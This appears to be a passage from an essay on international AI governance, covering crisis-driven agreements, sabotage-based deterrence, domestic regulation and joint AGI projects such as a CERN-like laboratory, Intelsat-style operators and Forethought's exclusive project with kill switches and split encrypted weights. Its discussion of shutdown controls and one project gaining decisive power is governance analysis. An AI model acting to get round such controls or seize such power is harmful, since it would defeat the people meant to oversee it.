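### Whether agreement needs a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that better summits will not produce a binding agreement. The United States can regulate its companies at home whenever it wants, so it has no reason to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Many other countries worry more about losing access to AI than about its dangers. International institutions also cannot force anyone to comply.

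They think rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster makes the danger of doing nothing obvious. The Chernobyl nuclear accident led to international safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. But the disjointed response to COVID-19 shows that governments can also fail to coordinate in a crisis. They should therefore prepare by drafting treaties, agreeing on unacceptable risks, giving their AI safety institutes emergency powers and building ways to shut models down.

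The paper came out in March 2026, and the Hugging Face attack in July was a small test of its argument. Within three months of the attack, the Security Council had discussed frontier AI, about 20 countries had called for a new institution, and the US and China had agreed on an incident channel. None of these steps limits what anyone can build. The attack was also not the only cause, since Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start an AI dialogue.

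There have also been exceptions. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons from orbit, although nobody had attacked from there. They gave up little by doing so, whereas a limit on frontier AI would require both countries to give up a great deal. The argument about incentives is strong for binding limits and weaker for measures that require little sacrifice, such as reporting incidents.

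Relying on a crisis is also dangerous. An accident might be too small to change anyone's mind or too large to recover from, and a government that blamed its rival might speed up its own programme. The advice to prepare is sound even if the prediction is wrong, because a treaty drafted in advance would also help leaders who decided to act without a disaster.

### Deterrence without an authority

Rivals might restrain each other without agreeing on anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed close to letting that rival dominate them. They could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, cut the power to a data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. Since every country would expect this, none would try to dominate the others.

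Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments make clear what they would attack and why, and build data centres away from cities. They also want countries to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, so their full strategy involves more coordination than deterrence alone. But the deterrence needs no common authority, so if it worked, it would be a counterexample to the claim that restraint between states requires one.

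A state would first have to recognise a dangerous project in time. Suppose one in ten large training runs is an attempt at dominance, and a spy agency flags 80% of those attempts but also 20% of the harmless runs. Out of 100 runs, it would flag eight dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones. If the state attacked every flagged run, about 70% of its attacks would hit harmless ones. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect, because a country usually knows when a bomb has exploded on its territory.

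Sabotage might also fail. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an attack on one data centre may set them back only a few weeks. They could also spread the work over many sites or move it underground. And a cyberattack strong enough to stop a project permanently might look like the start of a war.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, object that this scheme asks states to attack first, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Leaders would have to judge whether a rival's progress justified a war, perhaps with only days to decide. A country that feared sabotage might also hide its work, which would increase suspicion. Deterrence would not prevent an accident in a project that seemed too ordinary to attack.

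Despite these objections, fear of sabotage might discourage an open race for dominance, even if nobody could be sure that an attack would succeed. But relying on this threat would be safer if rivals could inspect each other's largest data centres and correct false alarms, which would require an agreement.

### Whether domestic rules can last alone

A country can keep many AI rules without an international agreement. The EU's powers over models in its market do not depend on what China does. A government can require tests before release, make companies report incidents, hold them liable for harm, and apply the same rules to foreign companies that sell in its market. These rules cost developers money and perhaps delay releases by a few weeks, a burden that a large market can probably sustain indefinitely.

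Limits on the speed of research are different, because the pressure to lift them would grow as the American lead over China shrank. Congress could write a law that suspended such a limit once Chinese developers came within, say, three months of American ones. That provision would make the law easier to pass, but American developers would resume racing when the race was closest. A slowdown that has to last for years therefore needs China's cooperation, or some other way to slow Chinese developers.

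Two countries can cooperate without a world agency. American and Chinese inspectors could visit each other's data centres, as American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites in the late 1980s. The case for an agency gets stronger as more countries reach the frontier. If ten countries each had to inspect the other nine, they would need 90 sets of inspections, while a shared inspectorate would need ten. The countries could also divide the work among a few inspectorates, as long as each country trusted the ones that examined its rivals.

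## Joint international development of AI

Countries could build advanced AI together instead of inspecting one another's laboratories. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the name for very different institutions. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent opinion on the form or purpose of such a body.

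| Project | Who joins | Who pays | Who decides | Who holds the weights | May others build frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared laboratory, like CERN | States that sign its treaty | Members, according to national income | Members, with one vote each | The laboratory, which might publish them | Yes |
| Jointly owned operator, like the satellite organisation Intelsat | States that invest | Members, who also share the profits | Members, with votes weighted by use or investment | The operator | Yes, unless members agree not to |
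| Allied public-private partnership | The US, its allies and companies | All of them | Mainly the US government | The partnership, perhaps with copies for licensed organisations | Yes, at first |
| Middle-power consortium | Countries other than the US and China | Members, in money, computing power or staff | Managers whom the members oversee | The founders choose | Yes |
| Exclusive project | The US, chosen allies and later investors | Investors | Member states, with votes weighted by investment | The founding states, each with an encrypted part | Only with the project's permission |

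Only the exclusive project counts as centralised development, though any of the others could become exclusive if its members agreed to absorb or shut down rival projects.

### CERN and ITER

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators, which had outgrown national budgets. It now has about 25 members. The founders chose neutral Switzerland as its site to keep it open to scientists from many countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The European Commission has borrowed CERN's name for its own AI plans, but a spokeswoman told Swissinfo that these were normally for EU countries, which would leave Switzerland out.

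CERN has built its accelerators one at a time, so its members could judge each one before paying for the next. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, started in 2008, about three years late, and a fault soon shut it down for more than a year. Physicists then used it to find the Higgs boson, their main target.

CERN's way of sharing the cost of very expensive equipment would work for AI too, but its openness would not. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. An AI laboratory that did the same would give its methods, and perhaps its weights, to everyone. CERN also has no special skill in building large AI models. When it wanted one for physics, it partnered with the French company Mistral, as CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports.

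ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, is the usual warning against joint projects. Its 35 countries include the United States, China and Russia, and Russia still has a role despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). ITER was due to start in the mid-2010s but is now due to start in 2034, about 18 years late, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, and the latest postponement will cost about €5 billion. Auditors now expect Europe's share of the cost to reach €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026).

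Some of ITER's problems came from its parts, which members make separately and send to France. After tests in 2021 revealed cracks in a heat shield's cooling pipes, the project decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted a section of the reactor back out. Meanwhile, others have started building their own fusion machines, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* counts 66 private fusion projects worldwide.

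A delay of even two years would leave an AI project far behind the frontier. But ITER is unusually hard to build and nobody has built a machine like it before, while companies routinely build AI data centres. ITER's record is a better argument against dividing the construction work among countries than against sharing the cost.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, is a closer comparison because satellites had commercial and strategic value. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Congress created COMSAT in 1962 as a private company that would work with other countries on a satellite network. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed a temporary agreement that set up Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

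Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system. The US began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5%. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

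Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, eight years after President Kennedy first committed the US to a global satellite system. It bought its satellites from outside companies, and it avoided one of ITER's problems by giving members' industries a share of the work only if their price and quality were competitive.

Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, began to move management away from COMSAT, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems, which the temporary agreement had not allowed. Intelsat later lost business to those systems and to fibre-optic cables. In 2001 its members privatised it, partly because the end of the Cold War had weakened America's interest in winning over poorer countries.

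Forethought concludes from the history of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, that a leading country will share some control if it keeps most of the votes, and that a small group can reach a temporary agreement quickly. Both lessons seem sound, but Intelsat only lost customers to rival satellites, whereas a joint AI project meant to stop a dangerous race would fail if a serious rival appeared.

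The balance of power may also shift further toward the leading country. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. If a joint project's AI began to improve itself, the country with the most control over it might become stronger every month and have less reason to renegotiate.

### A consortium of middle powers

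*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford University research group, proposes a joint AI programme for countries that have talent and money but cannot reach the frontier alone. The paper, by 29 researchers and policy experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls these countries "bridge powers". If they buy American or Chinese AI, they depend on a supplier that can cut them off, and if they do without it, their economies and armies fall behind.

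*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes other countries as collateral damage of the export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June. Leicht previously argued for bargaining with Washington and still thinks that is the best option. But if frontier AI proves decisive and America stays this unpredictable, he thinks a country that wants real independence will need its own frontier system.

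The resources available to such a consortium are modest. Abecassis and colleagues compare computing power in October 2025, measured in H100 chips or their equivalent. The United States had 1,079,000, China had 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. But the European Union plans five data centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would multiply that last figure several times. It has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing. The costs they project are for a single training run and for the group of computers needed to do it:

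| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computer cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

On these figures, the members could afford to build one frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that staying at the frontier would cost much more. At the ratio of research compute to training compute that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, a developer with a $6.6 billion training run would need about $66 billion of research compute. The EU's €20 billion is roughly half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone.

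Abecassis and colleagues reply that the consortium could use its money better than companies do, because it would not have to seek short-term profits and could try methods that rely less on scale. They note that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. That is good evidence that the consortium could follow the leaders, but weaker evidence that it could catch up with them, because followers save money by learning from the leaders' work.

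They also found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. This figure includes people such as French researchers at Californian companies, whom the consortium would have to persuade to move. Good salaries and a commitment to safety might attract some of them. However, being highly cited does not prove that a researcher can train a frontier model.

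Governments have started on a much smaller scale. In September 2026 Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million to LawZero, Bengio's organisation, which is developing an AI system that could help supervise AI agents, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Project Tapestry is looser. Countries and institutions would help train a shared model, but each would keep control of its own data and the versions it adapts. The AI Alliance (2026) announced that India's BharatGen joined in June.

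A consortium that reached the frontier would add a developer to the race. If each developer carried an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, adding a sixth developer would raise the total risk from 4.9% to 5.9%. The consortium would also start behind the others, a position that made players less careful in Domingos and Han's experiment. Abecassis and colleagues hope instead that a responsible public project would attract scarce researchers and push companies to match its standards. They also think its members would have more influence over international rules.

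A consortium could intensify the race and give its members bargaining power, but both effects depend on it keeping up with the leading developers. One that stayed two years behind would add little to the race and have little to bargain with. One that specialised in supervising other developers' AI, as LawZero plans to, might improve safety without trying to overtake them, but it would not give its members the independence that Leicht has in mind.

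### An allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, who designed the chip agency described earlier, also proposed a joint project between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which an American company leads the work and allies share the cost. He puts the F-35 programme's cost at $400 billion before running costs and admits that it is notorious for delays and overspending.

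He ranks three ways of building advanced AI by seven desiderata, qualities that such a project should have. A rank of 1 is best.

| Quality | What it means | Companies | One country | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept it as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves cannot steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys a model before tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
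| Non-adversarial | It avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Its owner is unlikely to use it to control or harm people | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Much of the allied project's advantage comes from its expected lead. It would include most of the companies and countries that make advanced chips, so it could take time to work on safety and still stay ahead. Planning a surprise attack in secret would also be harder, because several governments would have to agree or be fooled.

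The ranks show the order of the options but not how far apart they are. Adding them gives 10 for the allies and 16 for each of the others, but the total treats a small gain in legitimacy as equal to a large loss of feasibility. Belfield presents the comparison as a contribution to the debate and doesn't claim to settle it. The comparison leaves out regulated companies, although he proposes strict regulation in the same paper. Regulation would probably improve the companies' ranks for safety and security.

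The top rank for avoiding misuse is doubtful too. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions, with the data centres in the US and American agencies in charge of security. Allies could complain, or leave and take their money and chips. Threatening to leave would give them strong leverage while the project is being built, but little once it has a superhuman AI and the chips to run it.

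The project would begin with one frontier model and expand only if that went well. It would have to order the next generation of chips, because companies would already have bought the current one. Later it could absorb other developers without a legal ban. Chip makers would sell their best chips first, or only, to the project, and other companies would get them a generation later. At that point the project would become centralised development, with control of chips limiting who could build frontier models, as a licence would.

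### A project with exclusive rights

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes exclusivity from the start. The project's founders would be the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that China might then join later as an ordinary member.

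The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would make AGI arrive sooner, but Forethought accepts this because a developer with a big lead could stop and start when it needed to.

Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, members would promise not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. Non-members that kept to the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members. The project would grant permission for larger training runs, influence the supply of chips and build AGI itself. This arrangement would fit the strong form of the claim wherever the project's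 rules applied.

The US would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that kept to the limit would receive 10%, half divided equally and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies could not vote.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the values developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

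If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes. The US would then have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. Only the second condition, the need for five other founders, would restrain it, and the draft treaty leaves that condition out.

Besides voting rules, Forethought proposes safeguards meant to stop the US from seizing the project once AGI exists. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them. But a model has to be unlocked before anyone can use it, and whoever controls the data centre at that moment might copy it. Forethought suspects that the US would reject the kill switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only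 its own chips.

The proposal is in some tension with Forethought's 2024 comparison, which was tentatively against merging the Western projects. Dividing control between governments is meant to address the comparison's main objection, the concentration of power. The researcher who wrote the proposal supported it only tentatively and has since become more hesitant, now expecting a milder burst of progress from AI that improves itself and more help with safety from ordinary commercial incentives.

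Exclusivity would also last only as long as non-members respected it. If China stayed outside and trained larger models, the members would still be in a race despite having merged their projects. Checking whether China was keeping to the limit would require the same inspections and chip controls that a treaty without a joint project would need.

### Why the first project might have to be shared and temporary

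Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a more unusual reason for involving several countries: the board of the project that builds the first AGI could become something like a world government, even if nobody planned it. Whoever builds the first AGI decides whose instructions it follows. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, with an automated army and the ability to stop anyone else from catching up.

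If there is a serious possibility that a joint AI project will gain political power, its board should look more like a government than a company. Forethought argues that company boards have never had to restrain political power, and that if one government in the project became authoritarian, the others could resist it. Forethought proposes giving each country a fixed, weighted share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

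The arrangement should also be temporary, because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and people may do better later with AI's help. Under the draft treaty, members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The plan's time limit is weak because a project powerful enough to govern the world could ignore it. The limit would have more force if the keys to the data centres expired on the same day, so that a failure to agree on new terms shut the project down. But by then hospitals and power grids might depend on the project's AI, which would give everyone a reason to extend the old terms. Finke adds that a fixed expiry date gives interested parties an obvious moment to lobby for or against renewal.

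Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that every country governs. Going from one ruler to a coalition of 100 million people makes the number of people represented 100 million times larger, whereas going from hundreds of millions to the whole world makes it about ten times larger. This arithmetic shows why avoiding a dictator matters most. But it accounts for little of what the excluded billions would lose, and it overstates how much a coalition shares power if one member can make every ordinary decision.

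The argument also applies only if progress after AGI is very fast and one project keeps the benefits to itself. Forethought claims only that this possibility strengthens the case for a shared, temporary project.

### Slow decisions, leaks and the countries left out

Joint projects can be slow because every partner wants a say. The proposers mostly address this by giving partners less say. Belfield would let the US decide after consulting its allies, and Forethought would let it win ordinary votes. Abecassis and colleagues would let appointed managers act freely under the members' oversight. This is the most balanced answer, but it leaves open how members would vote when they disagreed. By contrast, a kill switch for each founder would let any one of them halt the work at once, whether from caution or to win a concession.

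Adding partners also adds people who could leak. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, joined it as part of the British team. Suppose each of nine founders had an independent 5% chance of losing whatever it held. If each held a full copy of the weights, the chance of a theft would be 37%. If a thief needed parts from six founders, the chance would be about one in a million. Splitting the weights protects well against theft from storage, but it doesn't stop researchers from passing on what they know.

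Belfield points out that the US already shares military secrets with its closest allies. He would require strict vetting and secure, windowless workplaces without personal phones, and admits that this would slow research and put off many recruits.

Most of humanity would have very little power in either American-led project. In Forethought's, India would receive only about 1% of the shares without paying. New Zealand, with less than 0.5% of India's population, would have nearly twice as many if the eight smaller founders split their shares equally. India could buy more shares, but not a founder's right to help block major decisions. Forethought concedes that the membership is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only way to get the US to accept any real limits.

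Leaving China out is the hardest problem for anyone who wants a joint project to end the race. Belfield thinks including China would make espionage too likely. He would share some safety results with China and eventually let it check the project's largest training runs. Forethought would offer China profits and possible membership. China might still see a project that gives the US 52% of the votes and has first claim on the best chips as an attempt to dominate it, and respond by speeding up its own AI development or sabotaging the project.

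President Trump has ruled out building AI jointly with China. On 26 September 2026, just after Xi Jinping's visit, he said "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said a joint venture would give away American secrets, as MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* reports. He added that "anybody else" would want those secrets too, so his reasoning also counts against a project with allies.

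Forethought replies that allies have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and allied governments could threaten to withhold these machines or to start a rival project. Forethought accepts that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they will have no control over it.

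Intelsat partly counters Trump's view that a leader should not share. In 1962 the US was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a system alone, but it chose to work with partners because it wanted influence in poorer countries and needed ground stations on their territory. The US needs its allies' chip-making equipment more than it ever needed foreign ground stations. However, sharing a satellite network did not give its partners a technology that might overpower it, as sharing advanced AI might.
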